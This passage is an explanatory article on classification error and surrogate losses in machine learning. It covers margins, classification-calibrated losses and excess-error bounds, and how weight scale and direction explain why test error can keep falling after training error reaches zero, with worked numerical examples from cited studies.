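# Classification error and surrogate loss: why training past zero training error can keep lowering test error

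## Two measures of a classifier, and the puzzle of training past zero error

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or photographs into ten kinds of object. Engineers build one by collecting examples with known labels, called the training set, and running an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers, its weights, until its answers match those labels. They keep back other labelled examples, the test set, to estimate how well the finished classifier will do on new data. They usually want to know its classification error, or 0-1 error, which is the share of examples it labels wrongly. Training error is that share on the training set, and test error is that share on the test set.

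The training algorithm minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the error, rather than the error itself. This loss is still above zero when training error reaches zero, so training can continue. In many experiments, test error has kept falling while training error stayed at zero. The usual explanation is that the extra training widens the margins by which the classifier gets its training examples right.

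### Scores and margins

With two classes, most classifiers compute a single number, the score, and choose a label by its sign. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network computes its score with a much longer calculation. If the two labels are +1 and −1, the margin of an example is its label times its score. A score of 3 gives a margin of 3 to an example labelled +1 and a margin of −3 to one labelled −1, so the margin is positive exactly when the classifier is right.

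The classification error depends only on the signs of the margins, so a correctly classified example counts the same whether its margin is 0.001 or 50.

### Why the error gives training nothing to work with

Nearly all neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. The algorithm works out how the quantity it is minimising would change if each weight moved very slightly (the list of these rates of change is the gradient), then moves all the weights a small step downhill:

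new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

It repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step usually uses a random batch of examples, and one full pass through the training set is called an epoch.

Suppose a linear classifier labels 970 of 1,000 training examples correctly, and someone changes one weight by a millionth. Unless an example sits right on the boundary between the classes, no label changes and the error stays at 3%. The gradient of the error is therefore zero, and as Grosse's lecture notes *Training a Classifier* put it, "Gradient descent will go nowhere." When an example crosses the boundary, the error jumps, so there is no gradient there either. *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) calls the error "invisible to the optimizer". Other search methods don't offer an easy way around this. *Optimization for Training Deep Models*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning*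 by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, notes that minimising the expected error exactly is typically intractable even for a linear classifier, because the work grows exponentially with the number of input features.

Hence the stand-in. Not every smooth function makes a good one. Grosse tries squared error first, half the squared distance between the classifier's output and a target of 1. An output of 0, which is wrong, costs 0.5. An output of 9, which is emphatically right, costs 32. Training would work hard to pull that second example back, and might sacrifice other examples to do it. A better surrogate for classification keeps falling as the margin grows, and the standard choice for two classes is the logistic loss:

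logistic loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

Using natural logarithms, the loss for a badly misclassified example is roughly the absolute value of its negative margin. At a margin of zero, the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. As the margin increases above zero, the loss shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

### Three correct examples that still move the weights

A classifier gives three training examples margins of 0.1, 0.5 and 3. It gets all three right, so its training error is zero, but its surrogate loss can still be positive.

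| Margin | Logistic loss | Pull on the weights | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0 |

The third column is the steepness of the logistic loss at each margin, 1/(1 + exp(margin)). For a linear classifier, each step of gradient descent adds every example's features to the weights, multiplied by the example's label, the step size and this number. All three examples therefore still change the weights, but the one that is barely classified correctly accounts for more than half of the column's total, while the one classified correctly by a comfortable margin accounts for about a twentieth.

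Not every surrogate behaves this way. The last column shows the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), which support vector machines use. It is zero for margins of 1 or more, so an example with a margin above 1 contributes no gradient. If all three margins were above 1, gradient descent on the hinge loss alone would stop, while the logistic loss would still have a slope.

That slope never reaches zero as long as the data are separable, meaning that some classifier of the kind in use gets every training example right. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, give a short argument for linear classifiers. Let w* be a set of weights that labels every training example correctly. Adding a small positive multiple of w* to any weights raises every margin and so lowers every example's loss, which means no finite set of weights is a minimum. Gradient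 descent with a small enough step drives the loss towards zero and the size of the weights towards infinity.

### Several classes, and what a loss of ln 2 guarantees

A classifier with more than two classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that add up to one. The cross-entropy loss of an example is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. With two classes, it reduces to the logistic loss.

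The same quantity has a second form, which makes its relation to the error easier to see:

cross-entropy = log(1 + sum over the wrong classes of exp(−gap))

where the gap is the correct class's score minus that wrong class's score. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, use it to show that a loss below ln 2 settles the matter. If the loss is below ln 2, the sum is below 1. Every term in the sum is positive, so each must be below 1 too, and that requires every gap to be positive. The correct class has the highest score. In terms of probabilities, the correct class holds more than half, and no rival can match that.

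A correct label does not guarantee a low loss. With ten classes, if the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by only 0.01, its probability is 0.101. The label is right, but the loss is 2.29, just under ln 10. If the classifier instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.49 and one rival 0.51, the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. A misclassified example can therefore have a lower loss than a correctly classified one, and with ten classes, a loss between ln 2 and ln 10 does not determine whether the label is right.

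An average loss below ln 2 does not guarantee that every example is classified correctly. A thousand examples can have an average loss of 0.015 when one is badly wrong, with a loss of 5, and the rest have losses of 0.01. Lyu and Li use the sum of the losses instead, so a total below ln 2 means that every individual loss is also below ln 2. For 50,000 training images, that requires an average below about 0.000014, and real networks reach zero training error well before then.

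### The puzzle

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, call the stretch of training after this point the terminal phase. They treat it as starting when training accuracy reaches 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs), because several standard datasets contain mislabelled images that can keep a network from ever reaching 100%. They report that test error fell during this phase in experiments with seven image datasets and three types of network.

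This is odd if we look only at training error, which doesn't distinguish between the many classifiers that usually reach zero. Even for two points in a plane, one from each class, infinitely many lines separate them. Vardi's (2022) survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, describes the linear case with more input features than training examples, where infinitely many directions of the weight vector fit the labels perfectly. Some of them do well on new data and others do badly. Further training sometimes leads to a better classifier, although the traditional worry about such flexible models is that it would, if anything, fit accidents of the training set and raise test error. Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers by weighted vote, had already produced this improvement on a letter-recognition dataset in the 1990s.

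The gains from training past zero error can be small. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At epoch 400, the network misclassified 0.07% of its training images and 9.1% of held-out images. By epoch 2,000, the training error was zero and the held-out error was 8.92%. After another 2,000 epochs, the held-out error was 8.9%. That last improvement is two images in ten thousand, from a single run, which is too small to be meaningful on its own. The run is still informative because the held-out error did not get worse during 2,000 epochs of training after the training error had reached zero.

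Training past zero error does not always lower test error. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) describes five image networks trained on data with some random labels. After the networks had fitted even those labels, the cross-entropy kept falling and the margins kept growing, but test error plateaued. Any solution to the puzzle therefore has to explain why test error improves in some experiments and not in others.

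### The margin explanation in four premises

The *Deep Learning* textbook gives the common view that training continues to push the classes apart after the training error reaches zero, and that a classifier that separates them widely is more robust. Making this argument precise requires a measure of separation that does not depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by ten multiplies every margin by ten but changes no predicted label, so the size of a raw margin means little. The normalised margin is the margin divided by the size of the weights, which for a linear classifier is the length of the weight vector. With weights (3, 4), whose length is 5, a margin of 10 becomes a normalised margin of 2, which is also the example's distance from the boundary. The smallest normalised margin over the training set measures how close the boundary comes to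 any training example.

With that in hand, the explanation comes down to four premises:

1. The surrogate loss goes on changing the weights after training error has reached zero.
2. These changes raise the normalised margin, and do not merely make the weights larger.
3. Classifiers with a larger normalised margin tend to have lower test error.
4. The growth of the normalised margin is what produced the gains in test error that experimenters have observed.

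The conclusion needs all of them, and each can fail separately, so the sections below test them one at a time.

The safest claim is that the loss keeps changing the weights. For the logistic loss and cross-entropy, this follows from the arithmetic above. But the table also shows that the slope of the loss shrinks quickly as margins grow, so it can become too small to matter within any practical amount of training.

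A loss can fall simply because the weights grow, without moving any boundary, so a rise in the normalised margin has to be proved or measured. Soudry and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers on separable data the direction of the weights also changes, approaching the separator with the largest normalised margin. The theorems for deep networks are weaker. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, a paper about how machine-learning research should work, uses this convergence to the max-margin separator as a good example of a testable hypothesis. If it carries over to modern networks, the normalised margin in the last layer of features should keep increasing after training error reaches zero, and the direction of the final classifier should align with the max-margin solution.

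Proven statistical bounds on test error tighten as the margin grows, and for linear classifiers they can explain why the max-margin direction does well. For neural networks, Vardi warns that it is unclear how tight such bounds are, and whether they are informative at the training set sizes used in practice. A bound that allows 100% error holds for any classifier, so it can't explain why one does well.

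The claim that larger margins cause the lower test error is the hardest to establish, because other things also change late in training. Papyan and colleagues trained their networks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and cut the step size tenfold at two fixed points. Either could lower test error for reasons that have little to do with margins. The features that the network computes from each image were also changing. A run in which margin and test accuracy rise together therefore does not show that one caused the other. One would want to check whether test error falls when the margin is enlarged by other means, or whether it still falls when the margin stays the same.

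## When a lower surrogate loss guarantees a lower classification error

In the early 2000s, statisticians proved, roughly, that a lower surrogate loss guarantees a lower classification error. The guarantee applies to the loss on new data, but only the training loss reliably falls late in training. The guarantee alone therefore doesn't explain why test error can keep falling after training error reaches zero.

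The simplest link between surrogate loss and classification error is that the common surrogates are upper bounds on the error. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average hinge loss of 0.1 means that at most 10% of the examples are misclassified. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, argued that this cannot explain why surrogates work well, because minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the error itself, especially when the bound is loose. The bound also doesn't show how close a classifier comes to the lowest achievable error. Lin pointed out that an error of 20% can be excellent if the classes overlap heavily and very poor if a straight line almost separates them.

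### Excess error and excess loss

If 70% of the emails with a certain set of features are spam, even the best possible filter that sees only those features will misclassify about 30% of them. Let η (eta) be the probability that an input has the label +1, so η is 0.7 for these emails if +1 stands for spam. The Bayes classifier always picks the more probable label, and its error, the Bayes error, is the lowest possible. A classifier's excess error is its error minus the Bayes error. Its excess loss is its average loss minus the lowest average loss that any function of the input could reach. Both averages are over the whole population from which the training and test sets come.

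Calling those emails legitimate gives an error of 70% instead of 30%, so the wrong choice adds 0.4 to the error. In general, the wrong choice adds |2η − 1|, the difference between the probabilities of the two labels. A classifier's excess error is the average of this difference over the population, counted as zero for inputs where the classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier.

A surrogate is useful if minimising it leads to the same labels. For an email with η = 0.7, a score s has the expected loss

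0.7 × loss(s) + 0.3 × loss(−s)

because the margin is s if the label is +1 and −s if it is −1. This is lowest at a score of about 0.85 for the logistic loss, 1 for the hinge loss, and 0.4 for the squared loss, (1 − margin)². The scores differ, but all of them are positive, so all give the right label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call a loss classification-calibrated if this works at every input where η is not exactly one half: restricting the score to zero or the wrong sign must make the lowest attainable expected loss strictly higher. They proved that this is equivalent to a statement about the whole population. If the loss is classification-calibrated, any sequence of classifiers whose excess loss shrinks to zero also has an excess error that shrinks to zero, and for any other loss there are cases where this fails.

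A convex loss, whose slope never decreases as the margin grows, is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at a margin of zero and has a negative slope there. At a score of zero, the slope of the expected loss is (2η − 1) times the slope of the loss. If η is above one half, this product is negative, so a small positive score gives a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Because the expected loss is convex, its minimum is then at a positive score.

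The slope of the loss has to exist at zero margin. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to exp(−margin) for positive margins and exp(−2 × margin) for negative ones. This loss is convex and always decreasing, but its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. For any η between one third and two thirds, the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, which favours neither label.

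Classification calibration is a weak requirement. The squared loss meets it, even though, as Grosse complained, it penalises predictions that are correct by a large margin. Lin noted that a loss can meet it while heavily penalising margins above 1 and barely penalising mistakes. This is possible because the theory allows the score for each input to be chosen independently, so lowering the loss on one input never requires raising it on another.

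With more than two classes, a negative slope at zero is not enough for such a guarantee. Take an input whose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and apply the hinge loss to the margin between the correct class and its best rival. The expected loss is 1 when all three scores are equal, and raising the score of the most probable class by 0.1 increases it to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 1.1 = 1.02. The minimum is at equal scores, so minimising the loss does not identify the most probable class. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that losses of this form admit no useful general guarantee. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the softmax probabilities match the true ones.

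### From excess loss to excess error

A wrong label at an input also costs a minimum amount of extra loss. With a convex, classification-calibrated loss, the cheapest score that does not favour the right label is zero. Write θ for the lead |2η − 1|. The extra loss is then at least

ψ(θ) = loss at margin zero − lowest expected loss when the lead is θ

Bartlett and colleagues call ψ the ψ-transform of the loss. For the squared loss, the best score has size θ and the lowest expected loss is 4η(1 − η), which equals 1 − θ². The loss at margin zero is 1, so ψ(θ) = θ². The same steps give the other rows of the table.

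| Loss | Lowest expected loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if excess loss is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, max(0, 1 − margin) | 1 − θ | θ | 0.02 |
| Squared, (1 − margin)² | 1 − θ² | θ² | 0.14 |
| Exponential, exp(−margin) | √(1 − θ²) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 |

It remains to average over inputs. Since ψ is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values (Jensen's inequality), which gives

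ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss

for every classifier and every population. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that no better bound of this form holds for all populations. The hinge loss has a linear guarantee, while the squared and exponential losses have guarantees that shrink only with the square root of the excess loss. The numbers in the last column depend partly on the units of each loss, so the difference in shape matters more than the difference in size.

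The logistic loss also has a square-root guarantee, and Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, worked out the constant. The score s corresponds to a stated probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)), and the extra loss at an input is at least 2(p − η)². An excess loss of 0.02 therefore keeps the average of (p − η)² at or below 0.01, so the typical gap between stated and true probability is at most 0.1. For the label to be wrong, p and η must lie on opposite sides of one half. Then η is no further from one half than it is from p, and the lead is at most twice the gap. Hence the excess error is at most 0.2, and in general

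excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

The example is close to the worst case. Suppose η is 0.6 for every input and a classifier gives every input a score just below zero. Its error is 60% and its loss is 0.6931, while the lowest possible values are 40% and 0.6730. So an excess loss of about 0.02 can come with an excess error of 0.2. To guarantee an excess error of at most 0.02, the excess loss has to be a hundred times smaller, 0.0002.

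The average of (p − η)² measures probability calibration, which is how closely a particular classifier's stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Classification calibration, despite the similar name, is a property of a loss function.

### Why the guarantee does not solve the puzzle

Bartlett and colleagues separate three reasons why a trained classifier's error may be higher than the Bayes error: the sample is finite, the available functions may not include a good one, and training minimises a surrogate loss instead of the classification error. Their theorem covers only the third. They assume that losses are averaged over the whole population and that any measurable function can be chosen.

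Using the theorem to bound the test error requires the excess loss on new data, and a falling training loss does not establish that this excess loss is falling too. In some experiments the test loss rises while the test error falls. Applying the theorem to the training set as if it were the whole population would only bound the training error by the training loss, and in the puzzle the training error is already zero.

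A classifier can also have a high surrogate loss and a low error. Suppose that each input determines its label, so that the lowest possible error and loss are both zero. A classifier gives 1% of inputs a margin of −50 and the rest a very large positive margin. Its average loss is about 0.5, so the square-root bound allows an error of up to 100%, but its actual error is 1%. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of this in a linear model with noisy labels and more features than examples. When gradient descent is run to its limit, the model's logistic loss on the population is unbounded, although its error may still approach the Bayes error.

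The margin explanation also fits poorly with the expected loss when labels are noisy. At an input with η = 0.7, the best score for the logistic loss is 0.85, and any larger score raises the expected loss. Yet gradient descent on separable training data keeps raising the scores without limit. Large margins are the right target for the population only where labels are nearly certain. Zhang similarly found that, for the hinge loss, the margin idea is mostly useful when η is close to 0 or 1. He also complained that the usual margin argument mixes up the effects of the surrogate and the finite sample, which makes it hard to tell which explains a method's success.

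### Classifiers that cannot represent the best rule

The free choice among all functions is a large assumption. A linear classifier has one set of weights for all inputs, so a score that suits one example may harm another. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, showed how badly this can go with inputs that are single numbers. Here is their construction with particular values filled in:

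| Input | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.01 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.01 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

A classifier with a positive weight labels 90% of these correctly. The 10% it gets wrong lie a hundred times further from zero, so as the weight grows, their margins fall a hundred times faster than the other margins rise. Minimising the logistic loss therefore gives a weight of about −3, which misclassifies 90% of the examples. Its loss is 0.64, while every linear classifier that gets the 90% right has a loss above 0.69. The same reversal happens with any classification-calibrated convex loss, and making the outliers rarer and the other points closer to zero can bring the error arbitrarily close to 100%. Long and Servedio had essentially proved the same thing for boosting in 2008.

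The earlier theorem still holds here. Some non-linear function has almost zero loss on these data, so the linear classifier's excess loss is about 0.64. This is too large for the bound to rule out any error rate. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that classification calibration is relevant only if the class of available functions contains the Bayes classifier.

They also found a guarantee that holds under a margin assumption. Suppose that the inputs have length at most 1, that all scores lie between −B and B, and that some classifier in the class gives all but a share ν of examples a margin of at least 1. That classifier's average hinge loss is at most (B + 1)ν, because only the exceptions have any loss and none has more than B + 1. The classifier that minimises the hinge loss has no higher average loss, and each of its mistakes has a loss of at least 1, so its error is also at most (B +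 1)ν. With B = 9 and ν = 1%, the bound is 10%. No convex loss can guarantee less than half of this bound, and the exponential loss's worst-case error grows exponentially with B. The assumption ensures that a good classifier exists, but it gives no reason for training to improve a classifier that already makes no training mistakes.

A long series of papers by Mao, Mohri, Zhong and co-workers has tried to repair the theory for restricted classes. Their H-consistency bounds, where H is the class of functions that the algorithm can choose from, compare a classifier with the best member of H instead of the best function of any kind. Part of the motivation came from experiments by Long and Servedio in 2013. Zhong reports that in these, some losses suited to a particular class did much better than a loss with the classical guarantee. Such bounds also cover classifiers that have only nearly minimised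 the loss. Plain consistency, as *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out, gives no guarantee for them. The general form is

error − best error in H + error gap ≤ Γ(loss − best loss in H + loss gap)

where Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. For the logistic loss, when H can give any single input any score, one can take Γ(t) = √(2t). Each "minimizability gap" is the difference between the best average that one member of H achieves and the average one would get by choosing a different member of H for each input.

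In the four-point example, the linear classifier that minimises the logistic loss has an error 0.8 higher than the best linear classifier. The error gap is 0.1 and the loss gap is 0.64, so the bound becomes 0.9 ≤ 1.13, which is uninformative because an error can't exceed 1. The repair works only when the gaps are small, and Zhong describes the gap as something "that we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". The gap is zero for the class of all functions and, according to *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), in the realisable case, where the class contains a function that fits the problem perfectly. A network flexible enough to fit random labels probably has small gaps, so the objection is weaker for deep networks than for linear classifiers. Even when the gaps are small, the difference between training and test data remains a problem.

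Zhong's thesis also shows that the square-root rate is common to smooth losses, including the cross-entropy used for networks with many classes. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) avoids this rate by removing the curvature at zero. Its loss is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, and a smooth curve beyond. At an input with lead θ, moving the score from zero to 1 in the right direction lowers the expected loss by exactly θ, so the guarantee is linear, as for the hinge loss. With a logistic tail, the loss also keeps decreasing as the margin grows. On CIFAR-10 with corrupted labels, this loss beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. Mohri and Zhong attribute the improvement to the constant slope near the boundary, so it isn't direct evidence that a tighter bound helps in practice.

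### Fewer close calls, faster falls in error

The square-root bound is pessimistic partly because it must also hold for populations where many inputs have two almost equally likely labels. Predicting the less likely label at an input with η = 0.51 adds very little error, but it also adds very little loss, so such mistakes are hard to detect through the loss. The guarantee improves if such inputs are rare.

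Suppose that η is always at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The lead is then at least 0.8, and predicting the less likely label adds at least 0.368 to the expected logistic loss. Every unit of excess error therefore comes with at least 0.46 units of excess loss, so the excess error is at most about 2.2 times the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of at most 0.043 instead of 0.2. Bartlett and colleagues proved a general version for populations in which the share of inputs with η within ε of one half shrinks like a power of ε. Statisticians call this a low-noise condition. They call it the hard low-noise condition when η always stays at least a fixed distance from one half, as in this example.

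Cabannes and Vigogna (2023) point out in *A Case of Exponential Convergence Rates for SVM* that even bounds like these can at best guarantee that classification error falls as fast as the surrogate loss, although the sign of a score can become reliable much sooner than its value. Vigogna, Meanti and colleagues (2022) analyse this effect for several classes in *Multiclass learning with margin*. They assume that the probability of the most likely class always exceeds that of the next by at least some δ > 0. They call this a hard-margin condition, although it concerns class probabilities and not the margins of training examples. A learned function can then be far from the minimiser of the loss and still pick the most likely class everywhere, as long as its scores do not cross the boundary between classes.

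For methods such as regularised kernel classifiers, the chance of straying that far falls exponentially with the number of training examples n. The excess error therefore falls like exp(−nδ²/b²), where b is a constant of the method, while the loss falls only like a power of n. If δ²/b² were 0.01, doubling n from 500 to 1,000 would cut the exponential factor from 0.0067 to 0.000045, while a loss that falls like 1/√n would drop by 29%.

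Cabannes and Vigogna extended this to support vector machines, whose hinge loss the earlier proofs did not cover, and allowed close calls as long as they are rare. They also assume that each class's region has enough probability around each of its points, and that the available functions include one that comes close to the lowest possible loss. If a function whose scores change only gradually is wrong at one point, it is far from its target throughout a neighbourhood of that point, which adds at least a fixed amount to the loss. Once the excess loss drops below that amount, the classifier's error equals the Bayes error. This is a population counterpart of Lyu and Li's observation that a total training loss below ln 2 rules out any training mistake.

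In their simulations, the error fell exponentially when the more probable label at the noisiest inputs had a probability of about 90% or 75%. When it was 55% or barely above 50%, a thousand examples were not enough to reach the exponential stage. The theorem can therefore hold even when the exponential decrease would not appear at a realistic sample size.

These rates describe what happens as the number of training examples grows, but training past zero error adds no examples. During such training, predicted labels may likewise settle long before scores do. Test error can then fall late in training only if some test examples are still on the wrong side of the decision boundary and further training moves the boundary past them.

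## Scale and direction: how the loss can change while the errors do not

Many changes to a classifier's weights lower the training loss without moving the decision boundary. To separate these from changes that do move it, we can write the weight vector as its scale times its direction. The scale is the length of the vector, and the direction is the vector divided by its length. The weights (3, 4) have scale 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and the weights (6, 8) have scale 10 and the same direction. A linear classifier's score is its scale times the score that the direction alone would give. Since the scale is positive, it can't change the sign of the score, so the predicted label depends only on the direction, while the loss depends on both.

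### Doubling the weights

The three training examples from earlier have margins of 0.1, 0.5 and 3. Suppose the classifier also gets a test example wrong, with a margin of −1, and we double every weight.

| Example | Margin | Loss | Doubled margin | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| Training | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Training | 3 | 0.049 | 6 | 0.002 |
| Test | −1 | 1.313 | −2 | 2.127 |

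The mean training loss falls from 0.389 to 0.305, although no predicted label has changed. The loss on the misclassified test example rises from 1.31 to 2.13. A test set of four examples with these four margins would have 25% error before and after, but its mean loss would rise from 0.62 to 0.76.

A linear classifier's predicted labels can change only if its weight vector changes direction. In *Classification as Direction Recovery*, Vijaykumar and Reich (2022) calculate the effect of such a change when the inputs are spread evenly in all directions around the origin. Two linear classifiers then disagree on a share of inputs equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees. For example, if the angle is 18 degrees, they disagree on 10% of inputs.

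They also use the scale to tighten the guarantees that link excess loss to excess error. Rescaling a classifier leaves its error unchanged, so a bound on its error can use the excess loss of any rescaled version, including the best one. Their proof uses the squared loss, but the same step works for the logistic loss:

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss at the best scale)

If a classifier's test loss is high only because its scale is too large, the guarantee is as good as it would be with a well-chosen scale.

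### Networks and the normalised margin

Scale and direction can be separated in the same way for many neural networks. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c to the power L, for some fixed L. Lyu and Li note that ordinary fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, are homogeneous if their layers have no bias terms (added constants). L is then the number of layers. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network of this kind multiplies every score by 8, so the highest score stays the highest and no predicted label changes.

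Even without homogeneity, growth in the last layer alone can lower the loss. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that once a network classifies a training example correctly, enlarging the output layer's weights reduces the loss on that example.

To compare margins between networks, one therefore has to divide out the scale. For a homogeneous network, the normalised minimum margin is

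minimum margin / (length of the weight vector)^L

where the vector contains the weights of all layers. If a three-layer network has weights of length 2 and a minimum margin of 4, its normalised minimum margin is 4/8 = 0.5. After doubling, the length is 4 and the minimum margin is 32, and 32/64 is again 0.5. For a linear classifier, L is 1 and this is the definition given earlier.

### Why a low loss at a fixed scale means wide margins

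Changing the scale can lower the loss without improving the classifier. But if the scale is fixed, the loss can fall only through a change of direction, and a large enough fall must widen the smallest margin.

This is easiest to see with the exponential loss, exp(−margin), which is almost equal to the logistic loss when margins are large (0.0498 against 0.0486 at a margin of 3). Let S be the sum of the exponential losses over N training examples. The example with the smallest margin contributes the largest term, exp(−minimum margin). The sum is at least as large as this term and at most N times as large. Taking logarithms gives

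minimum margin − log N ≤ −log S ≤ minimum margin

So −log S is a smooth approximation to the minimum margin, at most log N below it. For the margins 0.1, 0.5 and 3, it is −0.445, a poor approximation to 0.1. With weights ten times as large, the margins are 1, 5 and 30 and −log S is 0.98, because the smallest margin now accounts for almost the whole sum. The bound of log N, about 10.8 for 50,000 examples, does not grow with the weights, so dividing by a large enough scale makes the gap negligible. Lyu and Li use this to define a smoothed normalised margin, −log S divided by the L-th power of the weight vector's length.

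The minimum margin can decrease during a step that lowers the loss. Suppose two training examples both have a margin of 1, and a change of direction gives them margins of 0.9 and 3 instead. S falls from 0.736 to 0.456, but the minimum margin falls too. By the inequality, if S shrinks by more than a factor of N, which is 2 here, the minimum margin must have increased.

The inequality also shows what happens if one finds the linear classifier with the lowest possible loss at a given scale R. Let γ be the largest normalised minimum margin that any linear classifier achieves on the data. At scale R, the max-margin separator gives every example a margin of at least Rγ, so its S is at most N × exp(−Rγ). The classifier with the lowest loss has an S no larger than that, which means that its minimum margin is at least Rγ − log N. Dividing by R gives

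normalised minimum margin ≥ γ − (log N)/R

With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.5, the lower limit on the margin is 0.431 at a scale of 100 and 0.493 at a scale of 1,000. Minimising the loss at a very large scale is therefore nearly the same as maximising the margin. Soudry and colleagues report that Rosset and co-workers proved a closely related result in 2004 for a loss whose penalty on large weights shrinks to zero.

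We therefore can't infer much about the normalised margin from a low training loss without knowing the scale. If a linear classifier has a total exponential loss of 0.01 at scale 10, its normalised minimum margin is at least 0.46. At scale 100, the same loss guarantees a margin of only 0.046.

### Test loss that rises while test error falls

Doubling the scale almost doubles the loss of a badly misclassified example. Correctly classified examples can't offset this indefinitely, because their losses are already below ln 2 and can't fall below zero. Soudry and colleagues conclude that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the validation loss eventually rises without limit if the max-margin separator misclassifies even one validation example. The loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps, because the scale grows logarithmically.

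Meanwhile the direction can keep improving. Suppose the four-example test set gains a fifth example with a margin of −0.1. If further training doubles the first four margins and moves the boundary enough to give the fifth a margin of 0.1, the error falls from 40% to 20% while the mean loss rises from 0.645 to 0.737.

The CIFAR-10 network that Soudry and colleagues trained, discussed earlier, shows the same pattern. They used a constant step size and no penalty on large weights. The table gives the values they recorded, where weight length refers to the last layer.

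| Epoch | Training error | Training loss | Validation error | Validation loss | Weight length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.1 | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 0.03 | 10.4% | 0.55 | 16.5 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.02 | 11.1% | 0.77 | 19.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.002 | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 0.0001 | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 0.00003 | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.54 |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the last layer's weights doubled in length and the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the network became far more confident in the mistakes it made. Dividing the validation loss by the error rate gives an upper limit on the average loss of a mistake, since correctly classified images also contribute to the loss. This limit rose from about 4, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 1.5%, to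 about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million.

The run is much weaker evidence that training past zero error helps. Validation error fell by 3.5 points in total, but 3.3 of those points came by epoch 400, when the network was still misclassifying some training images. From epoch 2,000 to epoch 4,000, with training error at zero, the validation loss rose by 17% and the validation error fell by only 0.02 points. The caption to the plot of the same experiment gives the final validation error as 8.3%, which differs from the figure used here by thirty times that 0.02-point fall.

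A rise in average loss can mean that many examples got slightly worse or that a few got much worse. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-Interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, examined the loss on each example. They first trained 95 small networks, with a hidden layer of 7 to 2,000 units, on 5,000 images of handwritten digits until they fitted every training label. For each network, they compared the epoch with the lowest validation loss to the epoch when training error first reached zero. In the narrowest networks, validation loss and validation error both rose between these two points, which is ordinary overfitting. In the larger networks, the loss tended to rise while the error fell. In a second set of 80 networks, some of them trained on images of clothing, the loss rose more on the clothing images, which are harder to classify.

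They then followed four networks more closely. The loss kept falling throughout training for the great majority of validation images, but for a small minority it kept growing, enough to raise the average. The images with extreme losses at the end had generally been outliers for most of the training run, and most validation images were never outliers. This counts against the common explanation that the average rises because many correct classifications become borderline.

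Some of the networks' weights grew along with these extreme losses. Venter and colleagues suggest that the networks were enlarging particular weights to fit peculiar training examples. Doing so would change the direction as well as the scale, and the weight sizes alone don't show how much each change contributed to the losses.

### Undoing the scale after training

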